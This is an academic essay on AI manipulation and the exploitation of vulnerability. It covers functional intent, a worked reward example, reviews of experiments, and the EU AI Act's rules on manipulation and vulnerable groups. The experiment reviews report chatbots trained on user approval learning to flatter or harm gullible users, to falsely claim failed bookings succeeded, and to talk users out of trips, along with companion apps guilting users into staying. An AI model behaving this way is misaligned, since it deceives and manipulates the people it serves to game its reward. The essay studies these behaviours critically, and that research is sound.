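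A technology can contribute to an injustice without being an agent, because it makes some beliefs and actions more likely than others. If people are entitled to the truth, as Klenk supposes, a recommender system that makes them more likely to believe falsehoods contributes to a violation of that entitlement. The system's influence may explain why some people believe an election was rigged, and Klenk concludes that these people are victims of manipulation. This doesn't require them to have a particular vulnerability or anyone to exploit one.

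The account seems too broad. Klenk accepts that low underpasses can manipulate people by preventing them from reaching a public beach, though those people may know what they want and why they can't have it. Cody's threat is also an injustice, and it explains why Valerie hands over her money, yet he coerces rather than manipulates her. Klenk could deny that the threat explains her behaviour in the relevant way, but then he would have to say what makes an explanation relevant to manipulation and not to coercion, which is a large part of what a definition of manipulation should provide.

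Even if Klenk is right, the exploitation view could still be true of everyone who manipulates, but it would not cover victims of manipulation who have no manipulator.

### Incentives and functional intent

Carroll and colleagues apply the word "intent" to software without deciding whether software has a mind. They start from incentives, which researchers can look for by diagramming what a system controls, what that affects, and what determines the system's reward. Suppose a recommender system is rewarded for clicks, and its choice of posts changes a user's tastes in a way that leads to more clicks later. The diagram then has a path from the choice of posts through the user's tastes to the reward, so the system has an incentive to change those tastes.

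A system may have an incentive to change people but not act on it, because with too little data or training it may never discover that changing them helps it meet its objective. There is also a remote chance that an untrained system producing random output could behave just like a skilled manipulator. Carroll and colleagues introduce intent to separate such accidents from a systematic pattern. On their definition, a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as "engaging in a reasoning or planning process" about how the behaviour affects some objective.

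This notion of intent is functional, which means it concerns what a process does and not what, if anything, it feels like. A chess program that sacrifices a knight after calculating that this will win the queen intends the sacrifice in this sense. Researchers have no agreed general way to detect such a process. Henry Ashton, one of the paper's authors, has proposed that a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. These conditions are hard to check in a language model because researchers can't readily tell what it foresees. Another possible test, based on work by Kenton and colleagues, is to change how people respond to a system and see whether it adapts to keep its influence over them.

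Functional intent could replace deliberateness in the exploitation view, but it matters what the system intends. A chatbot can plan how to win a user's approval without planning to use her loneliness, just as Dana means to keep subscribers without meaning to use their reluctance to disappoint people.

### Whose ends are served?

On the exploitation view, manipulation also serves the manipulator's ends. With an AI system, these ends could be the system's objective, the developer's goals or the user's goals.

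Kenton and colleagues use the system's objective to judge whether a person's response benefits the system. But Iago wants Othello's ruin, and it is not clear that a higher score benefits a system in a similar way. Carroll and colleagues add that the objective may not explain the system's behaviour. Language models learn by imitating text, and if that text includes novels whose characters scheme, a model may learn to scheme even though its objective was only to predict the next word.

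A developer more clearly has ends than an AI system does, but the system may not serve them. Carroll and colleagues think it plausible that recommender systems learned to promote angry posts and clickbait because these attract attention. The companies that run these systems have had to deliberately demote such material in users' feeds. If Carroll and colleagues are right, the systems were raising their scores in a way the companies did not want.

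Influence can also serve the user. A program that chooses the order of maths exercises is supposed to change what pupils believe. Such a program could still manipulate pupils for their own good, by frightening them into practising.

If "the manipulator's ends" means the system's objective, the condition excludes very little, since training shapes the whole system to meet that objective. If it means the developer's goals, the condition excludes a chatbot whose flattery harms users if the developer would have stopped the flattery after discovering it. That seems wrong, because the flattery works on users in the same way whether or not the developer wants it.

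### An example with numbers

The following example is invented, and its numbers don't come from any real system. A developer trains a chatbot on users' ratings. It can give each user an honest reply or a harmful, flattering one. The honest reply earns an average reward of 0.6 from every user. The flattering reply earns 0.9 from the 2% of users who are unusually hungry for praise, and 0.1 from everyone else. The average reward for each policy is:

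- Always honest: 0.6.
- Always flattering: 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.116.
- Flattering only the 2%: 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.6 = 0.606.

Training therefore favours a chatbot that flatters the 2% and is honest with everyone else. This is targeting, even though nobody has given the system a list of vulnerable users and nothing in it is labelled "vulnerable". It only needs a clue, perhaps in how a user writes, that correlates with a higher reward for flattery.

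The clue has to be fairly reliable. If the probability that a user belongs to the 2% is *p*, the average reward for flattering that user is 0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*), which exceeds the 0.6 for honesty only when *p* is above 0.625. Targeting also raises the average reward by at most 0.006, so although the chatbot has an incentive to target these users, it might never learn to do so if training is short or noisy.

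Suppose instead that the choice is between the honest reply and a plausible falsehood, which earns 0.8 from everyone because nobody notices that it is false. Mixing in honest replies earns less, so training now favours deceiving all users, and telling them apart would not increase the reward. Something similar may happen in practice, since Carroll and colleagues suggest that people who rate a language model's answers may approve of an authoritative tone even when the answer is wrong.

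### Dependence, response and planning

Someone who says that an AI system exploits a vulnerability could be making any of three claims:

- Dependence: the influence depends on the vulnerability.
- Response: the system's behaviour responds to the vulnerability, so that it would treat the user differently without it.
- Planning: the system represents the vulnerability and plans around it.

The flattery depends on a vulnerability, at least if the 2% would reject their appetite for praise on reflection. The chatbot also responds to that appetite, through the clue. But the example doesn't show whether the chatbot plans. It may have learned only that certain phrases from users go with certain replies, without representing what the phrases reveal about a person.

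The falsehood depends on a vulnerability only if the ordinary human tendency to make mistakes counts as one. The finished chatbot doesn't adjust to how easily a particular user is fooled, since it would give the same reply to a professional fact-checker. But the training process did respond to human credulity in a sense, because if people had been harder to fool, the falsehood would have earned less reward and the chatbot might have learned to be honest. So human credulity may explain why the chatbot behaves as it does.

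Each claim needs different evidence. A researcher can test dependence by comparing the effect of the same reply on people with and without the supposed weakness. She can test response by changing the information the system has about a user and seeing whether the reply changes. Planning is harder to test because it happens inside the system. Carroll and colleagues cite evidence that language models trained only on records of a board game can learn to represent the state of the board, so detecting planning may be possible. But they warn that a system may use different concepts from ours, in which case we might not recognize its planning as planning to influence someone's mind, even if it had that result.

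The table shows which of these claims must be true for manipulation to succeed, according to the main accounts, if we read "intention" in its ordinary sense.

| Account | Dependence | Response | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation view | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Susser and colleagues, shorter paper | Yes | Yes, through targeting | Yes |
| Susser and colleagues, longer paper | No | No | No, but the manipulator must intend to hide the influence |
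| Rudinow | Yes, unless there is deception | Yes, unless there is deception | The manipulator must suppose there is a weakness, unless there is deception |
| Barnhill's 2012 draft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Noggle's Mistake Account | Only on liability to error | No | No, but the manipulator must be trying to cause a mistake |
| Gorin | No | No | No, but the influence must deliberately fail to track reasons |
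| Renzo | No | No | No, but the manipulator must intend to interfere with the target's response to reasons |
| Klenk | No | No | No |
| Cohen | No, but it makes an influence more manipulative | No | No, but getting into the target's head counts |

On the strict version of the exploitation view, the flattering chatbot manipulates its users only if it plans to use their hunger for praise. Anyone who thinks that Joan manipulates her relatives without realising it might accept a weaker condition, that a system uses a vulnerability purposefully if it reliably responds to the vulnerability because doing so raised its reward in training. The chatbot would then exploit the 2%. This seems a reasonable extension of the view, since the chatbot gives its harmful reply to exactly the people it will sway.

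The extension doesn't cover the falsehood, because the chatbot tells it to everyone. Rudinow could still call the falsehood manipulative if it changes people's goals, and so could Susser and colleagues in their longer paper, provided a chatbot can intend to deceive people or hide what it is doing. Noggle's account would cover it if learning to say whatever people wrongly approve of counts as trying to cause a mistake.

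Klenk's account classes both replies as manipulative, because training selected them for the reward they earned and not for revealing reasons to users. But it also classes a chatbot as manipulative if it tells the truth only because the truth gets the best ratings, just as it did Dana's true statement about a discount. Klenk sees a risk that all generative AI will count as manipulative on his criterion, and agrees that this would blur the boundary between legitimate and illegitimate uses. He could reply that the truth got good ratings because it showed users their reasons. He may be right, but we couldn't establish that from the ratings alone.

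## Experiments on AI influence and users' vulnerabilities

Researchers have trained real language models in much the same way as the hypothetical chatbot that learns to flatter 2% of its users. Others have had thousands of volunteers talk to chatbots to measure how much the conversations can change people's opinions, purchases and donations.

How much an experiment on AI influence reveals about exploitation depends on how it deals with vulnerability. If the researchers measure a vulnerability in each participant separately from whether the influence worked, for instance with a questionnaire about self-esteem, the experiment can show whether the influence depends on it. If the system targets the vulnerability, by treating people differently according to whether they have it, the experiment shows that the system responds to it. If the researchers only assume the vulnerability, by attributing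 an effect to a weakness they never checked for, the experiment shows neither. When the only sign of a weakness is that the influence worked, every successful influence counts as exploiting one, as on the broad reading.

### Singling out susceptible users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, took language models that their developers had already trained to behave safely and trained them further to win users' approval. Another language model simulated the users and gave the feedback. Most of the experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, but harmful behaviour also emerged in Google's Gemma-2 models.

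In one setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist, and simulated users told it about a temptation such as taking drugs. Some users were "gameable", meaning that the chatbot could get their approval by harmful means, in this case by encouraging them to give in. The rest approved of sensible advice. The users' written backgrounds hinted that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving the great majority of users appropriate advice.

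The researchers also gave a trained chatbot two prompts that differed only in the user's character, and its advice changed accordingly, which is good evidence that it was responding to the user's character. The chatbot learned to single out gameable users even when the background didn't mention gullibility.

The researchers wrote the vulnerability that the chatbot targeted into the simulation, and nobody measured it, so the influence was bound to depend on it. The experiment shows that training on approval can produce targeting if some users reward harmful replies and can be identified from their messages. It can't show how many real people are like that. It is also an early result, from models that were small even for 2024.

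In another setting, the chatbot's influence did not depend on unusual users. The chatbot tried to book a ticket and failed, and only it could see the error. Users tended to give bad ratings when they heard about errors, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. The chatbot no longer learned to lie about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

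This looks like manipulation, since the chatbot raises doubts about the trip only to avoid a bad rating. But everyone who uses a booking service relies on it to report errors, so the chatbot doesn't exploit a vulnerability on the narrow reading. A defender of the exploitation view could say that the chatbot exploits the users' ignorance of the error, a kind of imperfect information that nobody can avoid.

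It is less clear whether these chatbots plan to exploit a user's weakness. When Williams and colleagues let a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, the reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and it often expressed a willingness to deceive users for their own benefit. Taken at face value, that would be paternalistic manipulation. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at a reply, and they draw no firm conclusion from it.

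*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger study, with real people, of whether personalization makes chatbots more persuasive. In it, 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a given position. Some models received information about the participant, such as their initial opinion and the reasons for it, or had been trained on personal data that also included age, gender and party. This personalization increased the average change of opinion by only 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no method of personalizing added more than one point.

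The researchers tested whether a model could tailor its arguments to a person's age, party and opinion on a policy, which a respectful persuader might also do. These details don't reveal whether the person is lonely or easily made to feel guilty, so the results don't show that targeting people's weaknesses achieves little. Other work on tailoring has had different results. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, cite a 2024 study by Sandra Matz and others, in which AI-written messages were significantly more persuasive when they matched the reader's psychological profile. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues suggest that the studies may disagree partly because researchers define personalization differently.

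### Whether measured weaknesses predict who gives in

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring vulnerability. Its 233 participants each considered three hypothetical decisions, either about purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or about emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and then rated them again.

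The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three agents. The neutral agent tried to help. The manipulative agent had a hidden goal of earning points, with 100 for steering the participant to one particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other two harmful options, and none for the good one. The third agent had the same hidden goal and a list of manipulative strategies from the psychological literature.

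In the purchase decisions, participants moved to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases with the manipulative agent, 59.6% with the agent that had the list, and 28.3% with the neutral agent. The paper's abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8% for the manipulative and neutral agents, but the gap is large either way. In the emotional decisions, the rates were 42.3%, 41.5% and 12.8%. Most accounts would count the influence of the first two agents as manipulation, because they covertly steered people towards options that were bad for them.

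Most participants found the manipulative agents helpful. But 28.9% of those who discussed purchases with the agent that had the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked about one. If the agent swayed these people too, that would support Klenk's claim that people can recognize a manipulative influence and still succumb to it.

Before the experiment, participants answered questionnaires about their personality, self-esteem, social support and susceptibility to online fraudsters' tricks. In the purchase decisions, people with lower self-esteem were more likely to shift to harmful options. This doesn't establish that the manipulation depended on a weakness, because the researchers estimated how self-esteem was related to decisions across all three agents together and didn't test whether it mattered more with a manipulative one. If people with low self-esteem chose badly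 ten percentage points more often whichever agent they talked to, low self-esteem would predict bad decisions even though it didn't make the manipulation more effective.

The finding about self-esteem is also statistically fragile. Its *p*-value is 0.03, and a model that includes many traits may well produce one such result by chance. The researchers also discuss the effects of unemployment and of trust in AI, but neither is significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

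To protect participants, Sabour and colleagues excluded anyone with a current physical or mental illness, which removed many of the people whom the narrow reading would count as vulnerable. The manipulative agents still succeeded in most of the purchase decisions. This is some evidence that AI systems can manipulate people who have no unusual weakness, though a healthy sample will include people who are lonely, tired or insecure.

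The manipulative agents in this experiment had instructions to consider the vulnerabilities that go with a participant's personality traits. But every agent received those traits, so we can't tell whether knowing them made any difference. The researchers report that the agent with the list used guilt more often in the emotional decisions (5.1% of replies, against 2.4% for purchases), and they say that it exploits "context-specific vulnerabilities". This difference shows the agent adapting to the topic, which it could do without knowing the participant's weaknesses.

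Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recorded 14 characteristics of the people whom AI systems and human persuaders tried to convince. The AI systems' advantage over the human persuaders was somewhat larger among people who knew little about the issue (7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4 points). This difference does not show that AI persuasion exploits ignorance, because the humans could have done worse with uninformed people while the AI systems did equally well with everyone.

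### Staying after saying goodbye

People can be vulnerable because of their situation as well as their character. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) argue in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* that users of companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with a chatbot, are especially open to influence when they say goodbye. Leaving without replying to the chatbot can feel rude, and most companies that make these apps earn more when users stay.

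The researchers examined six popular apps. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with each chatbot and then say it was leaving. In five of the apps, 37.4% of the chatbots' 1,000 replies used at least one of six manipulative tactics, such as saying that the user was leaving too soon or that the chatbot needed them. The sixth app, Flourish, which promotes mental wellbeing, produced no such reply in 200 attempts. That suggests companion chatbots don't inevitably produce these replies, but it doesn't show that anyone at the other companies planned them. The replies also don't come up in every conversation, since people said goodbye in only 11.5% to 23.2% of the real conversations that the researchers examined separately.

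To find out whether the tactics work, the researchers asked 1,161 US adults to chat with a companion based on GPT-4 for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. Participants who received a friendly goodbye sent an average of 0.23 further messages and stayed for 16 seconds. Those who received the reply "before you go, I want to say one more thing" sent an average of 3.60 and stayed for 98 seconds. Four emotional replies, including one in which the chatbot pretended to grab the user's arm, had smaller but significant effects.

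The "one more thing" reply kept participants in the conversation by arousing their curiosity, and several other replies prompted people to write more by making them angry. Expected enjoyment did not explain why participants stayed. In the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, 75.4% of participants repeated that they were leaving. Many also answered politely, even when the chatbot had been possessive.

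De Freitas and colleagues describe the farewell as a moment of "high vulnerability", but this is an assumption. They didn't compare farewells with other moments, and they didn't measure how lonely participants were or how hard they found it to be rude. Participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so some may not have wanted to leave.

It is also debatable whether curiosity and politeness are vulnerabilities. They are on the broad reading but not on the narrow one, because most adults have both. On the normative reading, it depends on whether people would be happy with these dispositions on reflection, so the experimenters would have had to ask them. Someone who stayed to hear the last thing a friend had to say would probably be happy with that disposition, but might well reject it after discovering that the "friend" was a program with nothing in particular to say.

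In a further experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges. They rated all five tactics as more manipulative than a neutral reply, although the exchange included nothing about the user except that they were about to leave. This is modest evidence that ordinary speakers can recognise a manipulative tactic without being told that its target has a weakness. But the participants may have assumed that companion app users are lonely.

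### Changing minds without manipulation

When people change their minds after talking to a chatbot, the chatbot may have manipulated them, persuaded them with good reasons, or done some of each. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied manipulation, but they call their measure of changed beliefs and behaviour "persuasive efficacy" because it can't separate the effects of manipulation from those of good reasons.

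The nine studies involved 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, who considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. A third of them read cards that favoured one side. The rest talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had hidden instructions to argue for one side. For half of this group, the instructions also told the model to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. For the other half, they told it not to deceive anyone or make up information.

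In the policy conversations, another language model detected manipulative tactics in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when Gemini was instructed to use them, and in 8.8% when it wasn't. If the tactics were responsible for Gemini's influence, the group that faced more of them should have changed more. In the policy studies, both groups changed more than the people who read cards, but they did not differ significantly from each other. In the investment studies, the extra manipulation helped strengthen beliefs that people already leaned towards, but it didn't significantly help reverse beliefs or get people to invest their bonus. In the supplement studies, it did help reverse people's preferences.

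The tactics had a detectable effect in some cases but not in others. The lack of a significant difference doesn't show that two effects are equal, but these results make it risky to infer manipulation from a change of mind. Conversations in which the model appealed to fear or guilt were less likely to end in the change it was promoting. This may be because a model appeals to guilt when someone is already resisting.

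Whether the group that faced less manipulation was manipulated at all depends on how we define manipulation. The model hid from these participants that it had to argue for one side, so Susser and colleagues' longer paper would probably count its influence as manipulative even when its arguments were sound. The exploitation view would also require a vulnerability, but the researchers did not measure vulnerabilities and leave the exploitation of vulnerable groups to future work.

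The 2025 study of political persuasion by Hackenburg and colleagues shows how much a model can achieve without a psychological tactic. Telling models to concentrate on facts and evidence produced an average change of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 when they were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Telling them to appeal to the participant's moral values, or to draw out the participant's experiences sympathetically, worked less well than the basic instruction.

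This might suggest that AI systems persuade people mostly by informing them, though the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues had similar results with newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Across 16,088 conversations with 4,055 people, the AI systems changed opinions more than lay people, professional canvassers and champion debaters did. They outperformed the debaters by 4.6 points on the same kind of scale.

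The AI systems seem to have won by making more claims. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and length, the systems made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against them. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. Participants were also very bad at noticing falsehoods, since the share of false claims they heard barely correlated (0.05) with how much they thought the other side had made things up.

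The researchers offer three possible explanations for the effect of the number of claims, but their data don't show which is correct. Each additional claim may add a little to the case. Making many claims may increase the chance of including the one that matters to a particular listener. Or people may treat the sheer number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong.

These explanations have different implications for the exploitation view. If each claim is true and relevant, someone who gives it due weight is reasoning well. If people are impressed by the number of claims, an AI system that overwhelms them with claims resembles Barnhill's speaker in Congress, who overwhelms her audience with acronyms before holding up a simple chart. Many people would, on reflection, reject a disposition to be swayed in that way, so it would be a vulnerability on the normative reading. If the claims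 are false, the system relies at least on the listener's fallibility.

If the AI systems succeeded by leaving people no time to think, we might expect their influence to fade faster than the humans', because attitudes that people form without much scrutiny tend not to last as long. After five to ten months, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, so the AI systems kept at least as large a share of their effect. This counts slightly against the idea that they succeeded by preventing reflection, but the remaining effects are too small for us to conclude much.

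### A test of the exploitation view

None of these six studies shows whether manipulation can succeed without exploiting a vulnerability. The table shows how each of them dealt with vulnerability.

| Study | Measured | Targeted | Assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | No, the researchers wrote it into simulated users | Yes | No |
| Sabour and colleagues | Yes, several traits | Possibly, but with no comparison group | Partly, in explaining the agents' strategies |
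| De Freitas and colleagues | No | No | Yes, at the moment of goodbye |
| Akbulut and colleagues | No | No | Partly, in the choice of tactics |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | No | No, only opinions and personal details | No |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Some personal characteristics, but only to compare AI with humans | No | No |

A better test would begin with a tactic that people agree is manipulative without considering whether it exploits a weakness, since otherwise the test would assume the answer. The researchers would measure a vulnerability in each participant before the conversation, then randomly assign participants to the tactic or to an honest alternative. Everyone assigned to the tactic would receive the same words, so that the system could not adapt to the participant.

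Suppose the vulnerability is loneliness and the tactic is the "one more thing" reply. The researchers could compare how many more people stay after this reply than after an ordinary goodbye. These invented figures show three possible results, in percentage points:

| Extra people who stay, least lonely group | Extra people who stay, most lonely group | What the result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
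| 0 | 30 | The tactic works only through loneliness |
| 15 | 30 | Loneliness helps the tactic, but the tactic doesn't need it |
| 20 | 20 | Loneliness makes no difference to the tactic |

The exploitation view says that manipulation always needs a vulnerability, so the most important question is whether the tactic works on people who aren't lonely. If it does, that would count against the claim that the tactic needs loneliness, even if it works much better on lonely people.

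Even the last result would not refute the exploitation view by itself, because the tactic might exploit a weakness other than loneliness, such as difficulty saying no. The researchers would have to measure several plausible weaknesses and look at people who score low on all of them. If the tactic still worked on those people, that would be strong evidence against the narrow reading.

Testing the normative reading requires a different measurement. A few days after the experiment, the researchers could explain the tactic to the participants and ask whether they were content to be moved by it. If the tactic had worked just as well on those who were content as on those who were not, it would seem not to depend on a disposition that people reject. Some participants might say they were content only to excuse having given in, so it would help to ask about the disposition before the experiment too.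 No test of this kind could refute the broad reading, because there is no comparison group of people who are not liable to error.

The experiment would also need a large sample. If half of the participants are lonely, the difference between the tactic's effects on the two halves has twice the standard error of its overall effect, so measuring that difference equally precisely takes four times as many people. Sabour and colleagues divided 233 people into six groups, one for each combination of two kinds of decision and three agents. Splitting each group again by self-esteem would leave about 19 people in each half, who made about 58 decisions in total. Even if we treat those decisions as independent, the margin of error for the difference in the manipulative agent's effect on purchases would be plus or minus about 24 percentage points. We could hardly have used the data to tell whether the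 agent was far more effective with insecure people or equally effective with everyone.

An experiment by De Freitas and colleagues comes closest to the right design. They randomly assigned 1,160 people to chat for 5 or 15 minutes and then receive either the "one more thing" reply or an ordinary goodbye. The reply kept people in the conversation about equally well after short and long chats. The researchers had thought a longer chat might create a bond that the tactic could use, but they found no sign of this. However, the length of a chat is not a vulnerability, and ten more minutes with a chatbot may not create much of a bond.

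The same experiment could test whether the tactic depends on loneliness if participants first completed a loneliness questionnaire. It would also be easier to justify ethically than an experiment that steers lonely people towards bad purchases, because the worst likely outcome is that a participant spends a few more minutes talking to a chatbot.

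## How European law separates manipulation from exploiting vulnerability

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, has separate rules on manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerabilities in its list of banned AI practices. Article 5(1)(a) covers manipulative techniques, and Article 5(1)(b) covers the exploitation of vulnerable people.

A statute's categories show how lawmakers chose to regulate, but they don't establish what manipulation is. Still, anyone who applies these two points has to sort particular cases, and those cases show how far manipulation differs from exploiting a vulnerability.

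### The two prohibitions

The fullest guide to both points is the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, two days after the prohibitions took effect. The European Parliament and Council have since amended Article 5 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which adds bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. These bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to the law firm Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). The online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the amendment rolled back nothing already in force, so points (a) and (b) still stand.

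Each point prohibits marketing an AI system, putting it into service or using it if the system meets all of several conditions:

| Element | Point (a) | Point (b) |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive | None specified |
| Vulnerability | None specified | The system exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
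| Objective or effect | Materially distorting behaviour | Materially distorting behaviour |
| Effect on the decision | Appreciably impairs the ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide as they otherwise would not have | No separate requirement |
| Harm | Significant harm to someone, actual or reasonably likely | Significant harm to someone, actual or reasonably likely |

The Commission explains that point (b) does not require an impaired decision because the people it protects are already less able to make an informed one.

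Its examples under point (a) include images that flash by too quickly to notice, background sounds that make users anxious, and a chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to scam people. That chatbot could fool a healthy, prosperous forty-year-old, so a system can fall under (a) without exploiting any vulnerability listed in (b).

One example under point (b) is a toy that gives children digital rewards and praise for climbing furniture or handling sharp objects. The toy takes advantage of children's curiosity and desire for rewards. That is enough for point (b) if serious injury is likely, even if the toy hides nothing and tells the child nothing false. So a system can also fall under (b) without using any of the techniques in (a).

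### A loan chatbot

Suppose a lender trains a chatbot to get as many people as possible to sign up for loans. The interest is so high that many borrowers will lose their savings, which is a significant harm.

In one version, the chatbot falsely tells every customer that the offer expires in ten minutes, and people who would have compared other loans sign immediately. This fits point (a), because the chatbot's deceptive technique stops customers from properly considering their options, and they accept loans they would otherwise have refused. Point (a) applies whether or not any of them is old, disabled or poor. Point (b) does not seem to apply, since the chatbot says the same thing to everyone.

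In another version, the chatbot states the terms accurately and lets people take as long as they like, but it offers the loans only to people whose messages show they are deep in debt. The Commission says that over-indebtedness can count as a specific economic situation even when it is temporary, and one of its examples is an algorithm that targets desperate people in poor postcodes with advertisements for predatory financial products. If desperation leads these customers to borrow, point (b) probably applies. Point (a) may not apply, because customers who understand the terms and have time to think may still be making an informed decision, though one could argue that picking people out at such a moment is itself a manipulative technique.

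If the chatbot gives the false deadline only to people in debt, it seems to meet the conditions of both points. The Commission would then ask which aspect is dominant. Point (a) takes precedence if the exploitation works regardless of people's specific vulnerabilities, and point (b) if the system is aimed at one of the listed groups. The chatbot would fall under (b), even though the same lie fell under (a) when everybody heard it. A system that falls under (b) may still be manipulating people.

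If the chatbot looks for lonely people and befriends them before it mentions a loan, point (b) does not apply, because the Commission regards loneliness as something anyone may experience and not as a social or economic situation. This makes the list in (b) even more restrictive than the narrow reading of vulnerability, under which severe loneliness could count as a weakness that most adults lack. Point (a) might still cover the case if the false friendship counts as a manipulative or deceptive technique.

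Finally, suppose the chatbot uses the false deadline to sell a cheap magazine subscription. The lie works on customers in the same way as before, but neither point applies because nobody is likely to suffer significant harm. The sale may still break EU consumer law, which doesn't require significant harm. The Commission describes some systems as manipulative but outside the prohibitions. It also exempts a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because it considers the health benefits to outweigh some temporary discomfort. Many philosophers would call that paternalistic manipulation. The harm condition therefore limits which manipulation these rules prohibit without defining what manipulation is.

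### Whose intention counts

The lender may never have intended the false deadline. Perhaps the chatbot tried many messages in training, and training reinforced this one because it got people to sign, much as the chatbots trained by Williams and colleagues learned to lie about failed bookings.

This would not exempt the lender, because both points apply to systems that have either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour. The Commission concludes that an intention to distort behaviour is sufficient but not necessary. It also says the objective may be that of the company supplying the system, whoever uses it, or the system itself. It expects some systems to learn manipulative techniques without anyone wanting them to, from examples in their training data or because human feedback happens to reward those techniques.

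The word "purposefully" in point (a) is harder to reconcile with this. The Commission reads it as covering techniques designed to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy, or that "objectively aim" to do so. This reading resembles functional intent, but it doesn't require the system to plan. A court could decide that "purposefully" requires more.

The Commission does not count "merely incidental" manipulative behaviour as a purposefully manipulative technique, provided that the supplier has taken appropriate precautions against significant harm. Whether a system counts as purposefully manipulative can therefore depend on whether its supplier was negligent. Negligence is a poor test of what a chatbot does to its users but a reasonable basis for punishment. The fine can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

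The Commission treats exploitation similarly. It defines exploiting a vulnerability as "objectively making use" of it in a harmful manner, which need not be deliberate. But a system that treats poor people worse because of biased training data does not automatically exploit them, since it does not target them. The supplier does exploit them, though, if it does nothing despite knowing that the system unlawfully discriminates against them and is likely to cause them significant harm.

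These rules differ a good deal from the way some legal scholars define manipulation. *Power and dignity* (Zardiashvili, 2024), a thesis on online advertising, follows Susser and colleagues in defining manipulation as influence that is hidden, successful and intentional. The Commission reads point (a) as requiring none of these. A technique may qualify even if people are aware of it but cannot resist it, so a chatbot that openly tempted a recovering alcoholic, like the rival in Gorin's example, could fall under (a). The technique also need not have succeeded yet, as long as it is likely to distort behaviour. Zardiashvili wanted to describe a kind of influence without judging it, whereas lawmakers wanted to prevent harm. A regulator who had to prove a hidden intention or wait for victims would prevent less of it.

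### What the separation leaves open

A reader could easily infer from the two points that European lawmakers rejected the exploitation view. Point (a) never mentions vulnerability, so they apparently thought manipulation can occur without exploiting one.

The inference fails because point (a) dispenses only with the vulnerabilities listed in (b). The false deadline works on people of every age and income because people rush when they think they are about to lose something. The Commission says manipulative techniques are "typically" designed to exploit cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or circumstances that make people easier to influence. To judge whether a technique distorts behaviour, it tells authorities to consider an average member of the affected group, though they may look at particular individuals if the manipulation is personalised. It takes this test from consumer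 law and cites a 2024 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice said that cognitive biases may impair even an average consumer's decisions. A technique can therefore meet every condition of point (a) by exploiting a bias that nearly everyone has.

One of the Commission's examples under (a) is a wellbeing chatbot that is supposed to encourage healthy habits but exploits "individual vulnerabilities" and gets some users to exercise without rest or water, until one of them has a heart attack. These users need not belong to any group listed in (b).

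The Commission also defines "vulnerabilities" in (b) very widely, to include cognitive, emotional, physical and other susceptibilities that can affect people's decisions or behaviour. This is close to the broad reading. Point (b) is narrow only because the vulnerability must be due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. So the law bans certain techniques regardless of the target, and also gives some groups extra protection that doesn't depend on the technique used. It does not sort influences by whether they use a vulnerability.

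The cases that fall only under (b) also don't count against the exploitation view. If the chatbot that makes honest offers to people in debt exploits them without manipulating them, then exploiting a vulnerability is not sufficient for manipulation, which is compatible with the view that it is necessary. Only a system that manipulates people under (a) without using any weakness would refute the view, and the word "typically" allows for such a system. But the Commission had no reason to look for one, because a regulator can ban the false deadline without knowing why it works.

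### Undefined terms

In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) complained that the draft Act adopted by the European Parliament in June 2023 left its central terms undefined. In that draft, point (b) also covered vulnerabilities connected with a person's "known or predicted personality traits", a phrase the draft never explained. They recommended protecting psychological traits in general, including suggestibility and how easily nudges affect people.

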